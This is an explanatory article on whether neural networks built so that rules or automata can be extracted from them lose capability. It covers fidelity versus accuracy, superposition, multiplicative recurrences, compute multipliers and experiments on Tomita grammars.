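# Do neural network designs that allow rule extraction cost capability?

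## Extractable rules, fidelity and the ways to measure a capability cost

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a body of examples. The weights determine everything the network does, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about how it will respond to a new input. Rule extraction turns a trained network into a list of if-then rules, an automaton or a program, which a person can both read and run. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and traces the first method to 1988. Some of the methods it covers work on any network, while others need a modified network or a special training regime.

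A network is extractable by design if its builders constrained its architecture or training so that rules could be extracted from it later. Post-hoc extraction takes rules from an ordinary network built without such constraints. A constraint may have a capability cost, meaning that the network performs worse at its task or that its builders need more parameters, data, compute or time to reach the same performance.

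### A rule small enough to write out

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. It needs two states to solve parity.

| Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Is the count odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | No |
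| Odd | Odd | Even | Yes |

On the string 1011, the machine moves from Even to Odd, stays there, moves to Even and ends in Odd, the correct answer because the string has three 1s. Its four transition rules give the correct answer for strings of any length. State tracking means following such a machine's state as it reads its input.

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each. If it has learned parity, its hidden states should fall into groups that correspond to Even and Odd. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, follow a procedure from the early 1990s. They record the hidden state after every symbol and cluster the records. They then count how often each symbol leads from one cluster to another, keep only the most frequent transition for each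 cluster and symbol, and merge states that behave alike. The result is a table like the one above. Because the procedure discards less frequent transitions, the table and the network can disagree.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity is the percentage of test inputs on which the extracted rules and the network give the same output. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) uses this definition for decision trees, but it applies to any kind of rule. Accuracy, by contrast, compares outputs with the correct answers.

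If a network answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and the extracted rules agree with it on 950, the rules have a fidelity of 95%. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the network was right or wrong in the 50 cases where the two disagree. Perfectly accurate rules would have a fidelity of only 90%, because they would disagree with the network on its 100 mistakes.

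In practice, some of the automata that Wang and colleagues extracted classified long strings more accurately than the networks they came from. This is an advantage for anyone who plans to deploy the automaton, but it makes the automaton an inaccurate guide to how the network behaves on long strings.

Capability cost measures how much less capable a constrained network is than an unconstrained one, and fidelity measures how closely the extracted rules match the constrained network. A design can do well on one and badly on the other. If the rules themselves are deployed, fidelity no longer matters, and the relevant cost is the capability gap between the rules and the best unconstrained network.

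### How much of the network the rules cover

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to explain networks by their internal workings, describes interpretability as a spectrum. Extractability also comes in degrees.

The most demanding standard is a complete program that is equivalent to the network on every input. *NN2Rules* (2022) produces one for the networks it handles, so the full rule list has 100% fidelity and exactly the network's accuracy. Such a list can be too long to follow. Keeping only some of the rules gives a program that is easier to read but slightly less accurate, and that matches the network on most inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues separately list completeness, the share of inputs to which any rule applies, since rules can match the network perfectly on those inputs and still give no answer for the rest.

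A circuit is the set of nodes and connections in a network that suffices for one behavior, such as closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Even a perfect circuit therefore leaves the network's other behaviors unexplained. To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check that the behavior survives, then disable the circuit and check that the behavior fails. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behavior.

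Labels on internal features are weaker still. A feature is a pattern in the network's activations (the numbers its units produce on a given input) that goes with some concept, and a label is a description such as "mentions a dog". In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on six levels, from presence in the activations up to an explanation of the computation. They point out that a feature with a good description may play no part in what the network does. Nobody can run a set of labels as a program, so producing one is not rule extraction in the strict sense. A design that yields labels with no loss of capability is therefore not necessarily better than one that yields a program with some loss.

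### Five families of design

Five kinds of constraint account for most of the evidence.

- In a multiplicative recurrence the input selects a matrix that multiplies the previous hidden state, h(t) = A(x(t))·h(t−1), and Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that this form can simulate any finite automaton. For parity, write Even as (1, 0) and Odd as (0, 1): a 0 selects the matrix that leaves the vector alone, and a 1 selects the matrix that swaps its two entries.
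- A discrete bottleneck is a layer that lets information through only as a choice among a finite set of codes or values. A person can list the codes and tabulate what follows from each, much as with the states of an automaton.
- In a sparse network most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train language models under this constraint and then cut them down to circuits.
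- A neurosymbolic layer has logical rules, gates or other symbolic operations as its trainable units. After training, a reader can take the rule straight from the unit, for example "output 1 if both inputs are 1".
- A program-like transformer restricts the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to operations that have counterparts in a small programming language such as RASP. A compiled transformer runs the other way: software computes its weights from a written program, and no learning takes place.

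### Superposition

Rules are hard to extract from ordinary networks partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighboring directions are 72° apart. When two neighboring features are both active at strength 1, a measurement along the first feature's direction gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. The excess is interference from the second feature. A network can tolerate such interference as long as few features are active at once.

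Writing down rules is harder. A rule that fires when the reading along direction 1 exceeds 1.2 would look like a rule about feature 1, but in this example it fires only because of feature 2. The method of reading also matters. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly once they are rare enough. The later layers of a network can therefore use information that a simple inspection misses. In a real network, the extractor also has to estimate the directions, because nobody knows them beforehand.

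Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. If the hypothesis is right, there is reason to expect that preventing superposition reduces capability, since a network can represent more features at a given width when they share dimensions. The hypothesis also suggests that a constraint can fail unnoticed. The same survey describes softmax linear units, which make the neurons in a layer compete so that each will specialize. The losing neurons kept small activations that still mixed many features, and a later normalization step could amplify them again. This is an example of leakage, in which information reaches the output by a route that the named concepts or rules do not describe.

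### Choosing what to hold equal

A comparison between a constrained and an unconstrained network has to hold the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the training compute or the running time equal, and the choice can decide the result. *The Efficiency Misnomer (2021)* compares three kinds of transformer and finds that their ranking reverses from one measure of resource use to another. One, the Universal Transformer, applies the same weights repeatedly, so it has few parameters for the computation it performs. Another, the Switch Transformer, stores many weights but uses only a fraction of them on each input.

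Comparisons between networks designed for extraction and ordinary ones are just as uneven. The full multiplicative update of Ebrahimi and Memisevic has one weight for every combination of new hidden unit, old hidden unit and input component. With 512 of each, it has about 134 million weights. An ordinary linear recurrent layer of the same size has about half a million, in one matrix for the state and one for the input. To match that count with the same input size, the multiplicative network would have to shrink to 32 hidden units, which is why its users often turn to factorized versions. The parameter count of a sparse network depends on whether zero weights are included. Scattered zeros do little to speed up computation on standard hardware, so a network with few nonzero weights can still be slow, and Gao and colleagues call theirs extremely inefficient to train and deploy.

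Comparing designs trained on the same amount of data favors whichever has the right assumptions built in, and this comparison matters most where examples are scarce. Comparing them at equal training compute suits language models, for which compute is the main expense, but does not account for whether the work can run in parallel. A recurrent network that must finish each step before starting the next may take far longer to train than a transformer that performs the same number of operations.

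The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of budget. Two networks may both be perfect on strings of the lengths seen in training but perform completely differently on strings ten times longer. Ebrahimi and Memisevic note that many popular sequence models, including transformers, fail to stay correct on longer strings in state tracking, an ability called length generalization. The constrained network can outperform the unconstrained one here, which makes its capability cost negative on that test.

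### From a gap in loss to a compute multiplier

Language-model experiments usually report loss, the average penalty for giving the actual next word or word fragment a low probability. A difference in loss is hard to judge by itself. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the activations at one point in OpenAI's GPT-4 with a reconstruction built from a small number of active features. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on a common scale, where 0% is the loss with those activations set to zero and 100% is the loss with them unchanged. Yet the resulting loss was what a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute would reach.

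The compute multiplier puts this second way of measuring into a formula. It is the number of times more training compute a constrained model needs to reach the same loss as an unconstrained one. Suppose the unconstrained model's loss falls with training compute C as a·C^(−b), where a and b are constants, and the constrained model's loss is k times higher at every C. Give the constrained model m times the compute and set the two losses equal:

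k·a·(m·C)^(−b) = a·C^(−b)

The factors a and C^(−b) cancel, which leaves m^b = k, and so m = k^(1/b).

The exponent b is small for language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) predicted about 0.054, and the estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) come to roughly 1/20. With b = 0.05, the excess k is raised to the 20th power, so offsetting a 1% higher loss takes about 22% more compute (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22), and offsetting a 5% higher loss takes about 2.7 times the compute (1.05^20 ≈ 2.65). These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any design, and they are sensitive to b. With b = 0.1, offsetting the 5% excess takes only about 1.6 times the compute.

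The formula also assumes that loss can fall to zero. Text is never fully predictable, so a better fit adds a floor, the irreducible loss, and applies the power law only to the rest, the reducible loss. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can make the fitted exponent less than half what it should be. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the reducible loss in one published law. Such an exponent applies only if k is also measured on the reducible loss. If the total loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.5, a 5% excess in total loss is a 20% excess in reducible loss.

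Suppose instead that the constrained model's loss is always higher by a fixed amount d, and let R be the unconstrained model's reducible loss. To match the unconstrained model, the constrained model must reduce its own power-law term to R − d, which takes m = (1 − d/R)^(−1/b) times the compute. As the curve flattens, R shrinks towards d and m grows without limit. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare a gap of 5% of the reducible loss with a fixed gap of 0.05, taking b = 0.15.

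| Reducible loss of the unconstrained model | Its compute, relative to the first row | Multiplier, 5% gap | Multiplier, fixed gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | about 100 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | about 46,000 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | about 4.6 million | 1.4 | about 100 |
| 0.05 | about 470 million | 1.4 | no amount suffices |

The two cases look the same in the first row, so an experiment at a single small scale cannot tell a modest, permanent compute multiplier from a barrier. A shrinking gap in loss doesn't prove that the multiplier is shrinking either. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) prove that if two architectures have the same exponents and the same loss floor, the multiplier is the same at every loss, while the difference between their losses goes to zero as compute grows. In their experiments on two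 transformer designs unrelated to rule extraction, the losses differed by only 0.022 at the largest size, but the weaker design would have needed an estimated 1.22 times the compute to catch up.

Scaling exponents may also differ between architectures. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) calculate compute multipliers by fitting a separate curve to each architecture and comparing the compute each needs to reach a given loss. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times the compute of their best variant at 10^20 arithmetic operations, and they project 2.7 times at 10^25. They also tuned the training recipe separately for every architecture, because a poorly scaled recipe makes any design look worse than it is. If a constrained network is trained with settings chosen for an unconstrained one, part of its measured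 shortfall in capability will come from the settings.

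## What theory says about the cost

Theoretical arguments conflict on whether allowing rule extraction must reduce a network's capability. Some concern what a design can compute at all, and others concern how much hardware, width or data it needs.

### Any finite automaton fits in a multiplicative recurrence

For parity, with Even as the column (1, 0) and Odd as (0, 1), the multiplicative update h(t) = A(x(t))·h(t−1) uses these two matrices:

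```
A(0) = | 1  0 |      A(1) = | 0  1 |
       | 0  1 |             | 1  0 |
```

The columns of the matrices are the automaton's rules. The first column of A(1) is (0, 1), so a 1 takes Even to Odd.

Ebrahimi and Memisevic prove their general result with the same construction. They give every state its own position in the hidden vector and every symbol its own position in the input vector. For each symbol, they build a matrix whose column j contains a single 1, in the row of the state that follows state j on that symbol. Multiplying the hidden vector by this matrix carries out the automaton's transition exactly, so the network is correct on strings of any length.

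A converse also holds for weighted automata, a broader kind of machine. A weighted automaton puts a number on each transition, multiplies the numbers along every path a string can take, and adds the products. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) defines it by a starting vector, one matrix per symbol and an output vector. This definition is the multiplicative update with a linear readout. *A Tensor Decomposition Perspective on Second-order RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result that purely multiplicative networks with no nonlinear step compute exactly the functions that weighted automata compute.

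Such a network can therefore be read exactly as a weighted automaton, but that may explain little about how it works. With 256 hidden units, each symbol has a table of 65,536 weights. The network may also have infinitely many distinct states. For example, if it has one hidden unit and A(1) = 2, its state doubles every time it reads a 1. The automaton gives a short list of rules only when its matrices are close to the pattern of zeros and ones above.

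### What the cheaper forms give up

With H hidden units and D input components, the full update needs H²D weights, or 16.8 million when H and D are both 256. A factored version builds the same three-way array of weights from R simple terms and needs only R(2H + D) weights, or about 197,000 when R is also 256.

One term can hold one transition rule, such as "in state j, on symbol k, go to state i", so R never needs to exceed the number of entries in the transition table. That number is 4 for parity and 2,500 for a machine with 50 states and 50 symbols. In Ebrahimi and Memisevic's tests, the smallest R that worked on long strings rose from 4 for two states to 2,048 for 50 states. The largest of these networks has 1.6 million recurrent weights, less than a tenth as many as the full form. Lizaire and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the network, each increase in R up to a threshold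 lets the network compute more functions, and that increasing R beyond a certain maximum adds none.

Other savings come from restricting the matrices themselves. A block-diagonal matrix splits the hidden vector into groups that never mix during the recurrence, so using B equal blocks divides the number of weights in the matrix by B. The table shows the resulting hierarchy for H = D = 256.

| Form of the matrix A(x) | Recurrent weights | What a single layer can track |
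|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.8 million | Any finite automaton with up to 256 states |
| Factored, R = 256 | 197,000 | Automata whose transition tables need at most 256 terms |
| Blocks of 8 | 524,000 | Automata that split into parts small enough for one block |
| 2×2 rotations | 33,000 | Reversible updates whose order does not matter |
| Diagonal, either sign | 66,000 | Parity, but not addition modulo 3 |
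| Diagonal, positive only | 66,000 | Not even parity |

If each input rotates a two-dimensional state, the order of the inputs doesn't affect the final state. Such a model can add numbers modulo m by rotating the state by s/m of a full turn for each input s, so that the final angle gives the sum. It can't track shuffling, because the order of swaps matters. Swapping the first two of three balls and then the last two leaves a different arrangement from doing the same swaps in reverse order. Ebrahimi and Memisevic show that the same limit applies whenever all the matrices that update the state are diagonal in one shared coordinate system, even with complex entries.

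A network can still compute parity when its matrices are restricted to real diagonal ones. Each 1 swaps the two entries of the parity state, which leaves their sum unchanged and flips the sign of their difference. The network therefore needs only a single number that changes sign at every 1. Mamba, a widely used state-space model (a recurrent layer with a linear update), cannot flip a sign this way because its diagonal entries are all positive.

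A random diagonal network may even contain the solution to parity before training. Ebrahimi and Memisevic prove that if only the readout is trainable, two examples are enough to learn parity with probability 1 − 2^(−H), where H is the number of hidden units, because each unit has a 50% chance of multiplying by opposite signs on 0 and 1. However, half of the units with opposite signs flip on 0s rather than 1s, so reading parity from them also requires the string's length. Without those units, the probability is 1 − (3/4)^H, which for ten hidden units is 94% instead of 99.9%.

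These limits hold for one purely multiplicative layer. A diagonal layer that can also add a term that depends on the input can store the latest symbol by multiplying its state by zero and adding the symbol. Its state then depends on the order of the symbols.

### Parallel training limits state tracking

Ordinary recurrent networks, which apply a nonlinear function at each step, can simulate any finite automaton too. But the multiplicative form is linear, so hardware can regroup the steps, computing A(x4)·A(x3) and A(x2)·A(x1) at the same time and then multiplying the results. A string of 1,024 symbols takes 10 rounds of multiplication instead of 1,024 steps.

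Regrouping full matrices adds computation. Multiplying two full 256×256 matrices in the standard way takes 16.8 million multiplications, while applying one to a vector takes 65,536. Multiplying two diagonal matrices of the same size takes only 256, which is a practical reason to prefer diagonal designs despite the limits on what they can track.

Transformers process all positions of a string at once, through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this limits what they can compute. If the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, then circuits of constant depth and moderate size can do everything the transformer can. These circuits are built from threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and the problems they can solve form a class called TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal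 speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

An automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement, can track five balls through a long series of swaps, but the problem probably lies outside TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates. Constant-depth circuits can reduce to it any problem in NC¹, the class solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits whose gates have few inputs. If TC⁰ contained the problem, the two classes would therefore be equal, and most complexity theorists believe they are not.

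*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) extends the limit to Mamba and to S4, an earlier state-space model. A product of diagonal matrices reduces to separate products of ordinary numbers, which constant-depth circuits can compute. If the input can select a full matrix, one layer can recognize every language that a finite automaton can. In the paper's experiments on a close relative of the ball problem, such a layer handled longer sequences at constant depth, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew.

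On such tasks, theory predicts that the extractable design is more capable than a transformer. *M²RNN* (2026) notes that parity lies inside TC⁰, so it is not one of these tasks, and the theorem does not explain any failure of transformers on parity for long strings. The limits also apply only to exact solutions at unbounded length. A deep enough transformer can handle any fixed length, and the proof does not cover transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back.

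Newer linear recurrences get much of the benefit of full matrices without using them. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that four layers of DeltaNet or RWKV-7 can compute any weighted automaton. Both architectures use a diagonal matrix plus a simple correction, and their early layers break each matrix the automaton requires into a product of such matrices. This makes the automaton harder to read, because its transition table is no longer in one place. A third design, the permutation-diagonal recurrence, keeps the table in one place. Each column of its matrix has at most one nonzero entry, so each symbol sends each state to at most one next state, with a weight.

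The same work uses circuit depth to estimate how much longer recurrent networks take than transformers when run in parallel. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens (words or word fragments), linear recurrences need about 3 times the logarithmic depth that suffices for a transformer, and nonlinear ones probably need 16 to 20 times the transformer's depth. But nonlinear networks can solve problems that linear ones probably cannot, such as following a path through a graph in which each node has at most one outgoing edge. A multiplicative recurrence may therefore outperform a transformer and still be less capable than a nonlinear recurrent network.

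### The compression argument

The superposition hypothesis leads to a more pessimistic conclusion, because a design that forbids overlapping directions needs one dimension for each feature. A standard calculation shows that allowing small overlaps lets many more features fit. If N directions are drawn at random in d dimensions, the probability that the cosine between a given pair exceeds ε in size is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is at most exp(dε²/4), some set of N directions keeps every overlap within ε.

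With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions. A layer without overlap would need 22 times the width to hold as many features, and a dense matrix between two such layers would have about 485 times as many weights. The number of nonzero weights could grow far less if most of the weights were zero, as designers of sparse networks hope.

The calculation is about storage capacity, and a trained network may use little of that capacity. The calculation also depends on few features being active at once, since their interference adds up. If some neurons respond to several concepts even where there is room to separate them, as the survey by Barez and colleagues reports, a designer could remove that overlap without widening the network. The argument makes some loss of capability plausible but gives no lower bound on how much performance a real model would lose.

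For automata, a version of the argument needs no hypothesis about features. Marzouk restates a classical theorem that an automaton must be in different states after two histories if the same continuation could lead to different results. An automaton that tracks which of 20 switches are on therefore needs 2^20 states, or about a million. A network can do the same with 20 hidden units that each flip sign when their switch changes. The network's rules can still be readable, because 20 two-state automata running side by side describe the switches just as well. The set of explicit rules grows large when the state does not split into parts that change separately.

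### Many models may fit the data equally well

A design can exclude most functions without reducing capability if one of the remaining functions is good enough. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability conflict only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin θ of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in this set.

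Semenova and colleagues argue that a large set of nearly best models is likely to contain a simple one. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is nearly best and that the class includes 5,000 simple models. If the simple models were random draws from the class, the chance that at least one was nearly best would be 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%. If only one model in a billion were nearly best, the chance would be 0.0005%. Real simple models are not random draws, so the argument depends instead on the assumption that the simple class can approximate the larger one well.

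They also propose an easy check to run before searching for a simple model. If several very different learning methods reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search is more likely to succeed. The search itself can be computationally hard.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the set would be large in practice when labels depend partly on chance, such as whether someone released from prison will commit another crime within two years. Noise makes the error measured on a sample more variable, so complex models do worse on held-out data. Analysts who notice this switch to a simpler class, in which a larger share of models is nearly best. This share, called the Rashomon ratio, was larger for simpler classes in experiments on 19 datasets.

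This explanation suits tables of data about people. It applies less well to language modeling, where the text is noisy but the enormous number of examples shrinks the effect of noise in their bound. It explains little about exact problems such as parity, which have no noise. Parity also shows that simplicity depends on the language of the rules. The automaton needs two states to compute the parity of n bits, while a decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 2^n leaves. A tree that always leaves a bit unread does no better than chance on random strings.

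### When a constraint raises or lowers error

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) makes the trade-off precise without defining interpretability. It assumes only that someone has marked some of the available models as interpretable, without looking at the training sample, and that the learner picks the model with the fewest training errors. The learned model's error then has two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error of any model the learner can choose. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing a model using limited data.

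Restricting the model class can never lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error. Suppose the best unconstrained model has an error of 5% and estimation error adds 7 points, for a total of 12%. The best interpretable model has an error of 8%, but estimation error adds only 2 points because the class is smaller, so the total falls to 10%. With 100 times as much data, both estimation errors would shrink tenfold if they fell with the square root of the sample size. The totals would then be 5.7% without the constraint and 8.2% with it, so the constraint would increase the total error.

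On this account, studies that find a benefit and studies that find a cost can both be right. The upper bound on estimation error falls with the square root of the sample size, but Dziugaite and colleagues note that it can fall faster when the larger class contains a nearly perfect model. In that case, the interpretable class may have no advantage even on small samples. Their bounds describe the worst case over a whole class, and a particular learning algorithm may do much better, so they cannot predict the size of the cost for a given neural network.

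Their last example concerns a different drawback, the computation needed to learn a readable rule. It uses yes-or-no rules made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. Unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can always learn such a rule from examples and write it in that form. An efficient algorithm can learn the rule if it may write it as one long list of three-part conditions, drawn from 8 million possible conditions when there are 100 variables. This workaround may need far more examples. Both forms can express the same function, so readability does not reduce accuracy in principle.

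### A representable solution may be hard to find

The same gap affects recurrent networks. Ebrahimi and Memisevic set the weights in their proof by hand from a known transition table. *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a linear second-order network matches an automaton exactly when its weights equal the transition matrices. The paper adds that this optimum is hard to reach when those matrices are unknown.

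Rotations can represent addition modulo any number, yet several of Ebrahimi and Memisevic's trained rotation networks failed on strings of length 500 after training on lengths up to 10. This may be because small errors in the angle accumulate. For addition modulo 50, neighboring answers are 7.2° apart, so a total error of 3.6° can change the answer. If the errors add up in one direction, each step can be off by 0.36° over 10 steps, but by only 0.0072° over 500. A network with slightly wrong angles can therefore do almost as well on short training strings as one with exact angles.

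Repeated multiplication also makes training unstable. A factor of 1.01 grows to about 145 over 500 steps, and a factor of 0.99 shrinks to less than 0.01. Because a purely multiplicative update has no added terms, rescaling the hidden vector changes only its length. Ebrahimi and Memisevic use this property to keep the numbers in range.

A network may learn the exact function but not in a readable form. For any invertible matrix P, replacing every A(x) with P·A(x)·P⁻¹ and adjusting the starting state and readout to match leaves all outputs unchanged. The parity network in sum-and-difference coordinates is one example. In most coordinate systems, the readable matrices of zeros and ones become dense, and a training objective that scores only outputs doesn't favor the readable version.

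## Experiments with multiplicative recurrences on tasks whose rules are known

In 1992, C. Lee Giles and colleagues trained multiplicative recurrent networks, which they called second-order networks, to recognize simple grammars, and then extracted finite automata from them. After each multiplication they applied a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number to between 0 and 1. To turn hidden states into automaton states, they divided each hidden unit's range into bins. With two bins split at 0.5, the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes the code 1, 0, 0. The number of possible codes doubles with every added unit, and Wang and colleagues avoid this by clustering.

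Much of the later work uses seven grammars over 0s and 1s that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. Their automata have at most six states. Grammar 1 allows only 1s. Grammar 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, so its automaton tracks two parities at once. Grammar 6 requires the number of 0s and the number of 1s to differ by a multiple of 3. Researchers know the correct automaton for each grammar, so they can check whether an extracted one is exactly right.

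### How often extraction finds the correct automaton

The 2017 study by Wang and colleagues covers only second-order networks. For each grammar, they trained ten networks from different starting states on strings of up to 15 symbols. They clustered each network's hidden states 13 times, using between 3 and 15 clusters. Depending on the grammar, between 50% and 100% of the 130 extracted automata were correct, with an average of 75%. Many failures came from using too few clusters, since three clusters can't produce a six-state automaton. On grammar 3, extraction produced the correct automaton after ten passes through the training data, when the network itself still misclassified about 1% of short test strings.

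This study also produced the automata that did better than their networks on long strings. The networks had only nine hidden units. They classified every short test string correctly, while the automata scored 93% and 98%, but the automata did better on longer strings of up to 200 symbols. However, the share of strings that break the grammar rises with length, so even an incorrect automaton will score well on long strings if it rejects most of them.

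Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the same procedure to five architectures in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Besides the second-order network, they tested a simple recurrent network, which adds the contributions of the input and the previous state instead of multiplying them. They also tested the LSTM and the GRU, whose gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The fifth, the multiplicative-integration network, computes one vector from the input and one from the previous state and multiplies them entry by entry, which approximates the second-order update with less computation.

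All five architectures had roughly the same number of weights on each grammar: about 1,220 for most grammars, 10,502 for grammar 6 and 30,100 for grammar 5. With 1,220 weights, a second-order network has about 20 hidden units and a simple recurrent network about 33. Every architecture reached 100% accuracy on the training strings, and the LSTM and GRU did so much faster than the others. But on grammars 5 and 6, only the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks ever produced a correct automaton.

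On this evidence, the extractable design took longer to train but was no less accurate on the training strings. The result is weaker evidence of what the LSTM and GRU had learned, because the clustering method groups hidden states by straight-line distance. Wang and colleagues suggest that gated networks may keep different states in overlapping regions and use the gates to tell them apart. A method that queries only the network's outputs would not depend on the layout of the hidden states. High accuracy also does not guarantee a correct automaton. On grammar 2, automata from the simple network were close to 100% accurate, but only about one in ten was exactly right.

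Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, trained more than 3,000 networks, using ten random seeds per setting. They dropped the simple network and added four bracket languages, in which every opening bracket must be matched by a closing bracket of the same kind. On grammar 6, the extractable design, the second-order network, was also the more reliable learner. Its own accuracy did not vary across seeds, while the standard deviation was about 16 percentage points for the LSTM, 24 for the GRU and 26 for the multiplicative-integration network.

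The bracket languages gave a different result. The GRU was the most accurate network, and it and the LSTM both came close to 100% with fewer hidden units than the second-order network needed. But the automata extracted from the second-order network were more accurate over a wider range of sizes. Their accuracy varied by 0.5 to 3 points across seeds, compared with 5 to 15 for clustered automata from the GRU and multiplicative-integration networks. No finite automaton can handle brackets nested to unlimited depth, so all of these automata were approximations. The GRU was more capable than the second-order network but yielded less reliable rules, which is the closest these studies come to showing a direct trade-off.

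Dave and colleagues also stopped some training runs on the Tomita grammars once accuracy passed 85%, to imitate networks that never reach perfect accuracy. Clustering still produced relatively stable automata from the second-order networks. They compared architectures with equal hidden sizes rather than equal numbers of weights, so their results don't show which design performs best for a given number of weights. Giles co-authored the 2017, 2018 and 2024 studies, so this evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers.

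### Training on short strings and testing at length 500

Ebrahimi and Memisevic extracted no rules, but they tested in detail how restrictions on the multiplicative update affect capability. They used three tasks, each with a modulus m between 2 and 50:

- **Addition:** add a sequence of numbers modulo m.
- **Random machine:** follow a randomly generated automaton with m states and m input symbols.
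- **Arithmetic:** work through a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications from left to right, modulo m.

Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained every model on sequences of 2 to 10 inputs, drawing 64 new examples at each of up to 100,000 steps. The models were trained only on the final answer and got no information about intermediate states. Ebrahimi and Memisevic tried three learning rates per model, kept the best, and then tested on sequences of length 500. The recurrent networks had one layer with 256 hidden units. The table gives accuracy at length 500 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

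| Network | Addition, m = 10 | Addition, m = 50 | Machine, m = 10 | Machine, m = 50 | Arithmetic, m = 10 | Arithmetic, m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiplicative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Factored | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Blocks of 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Blocks of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Blocks of 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
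| 2×2 rotations | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Simple recurrent | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Mamba, 2 layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The full multiplicative network is the only one that succeeds on every task, but it is also the largest, with about 32 times as many recurrent weights as the LSTM. The factored version has less than half as many as the LSTM, yet beats it on addition modulo 50 and on the random machine with 25 states, where it scores 1.00 and the LSTM 0.64. But on arithmetic modulo 10, the LSTM is perfect and the factored network scores 0.09 even on the short sequences it trained on. Whether the factored network is less capable than the LSTM therefore depends on the task.

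The networks fail roughly when the task requires more states than the block size. Partway through an arithmetic chain, an automaton must store the current value and, after reading an operator, which of the three operators it was. That takes about 4m states, or 40 for m = 10 and 100 for m = 25. A network with blocks of 64 scores 1.00 at m = 10 and 0.40 at m = 25.

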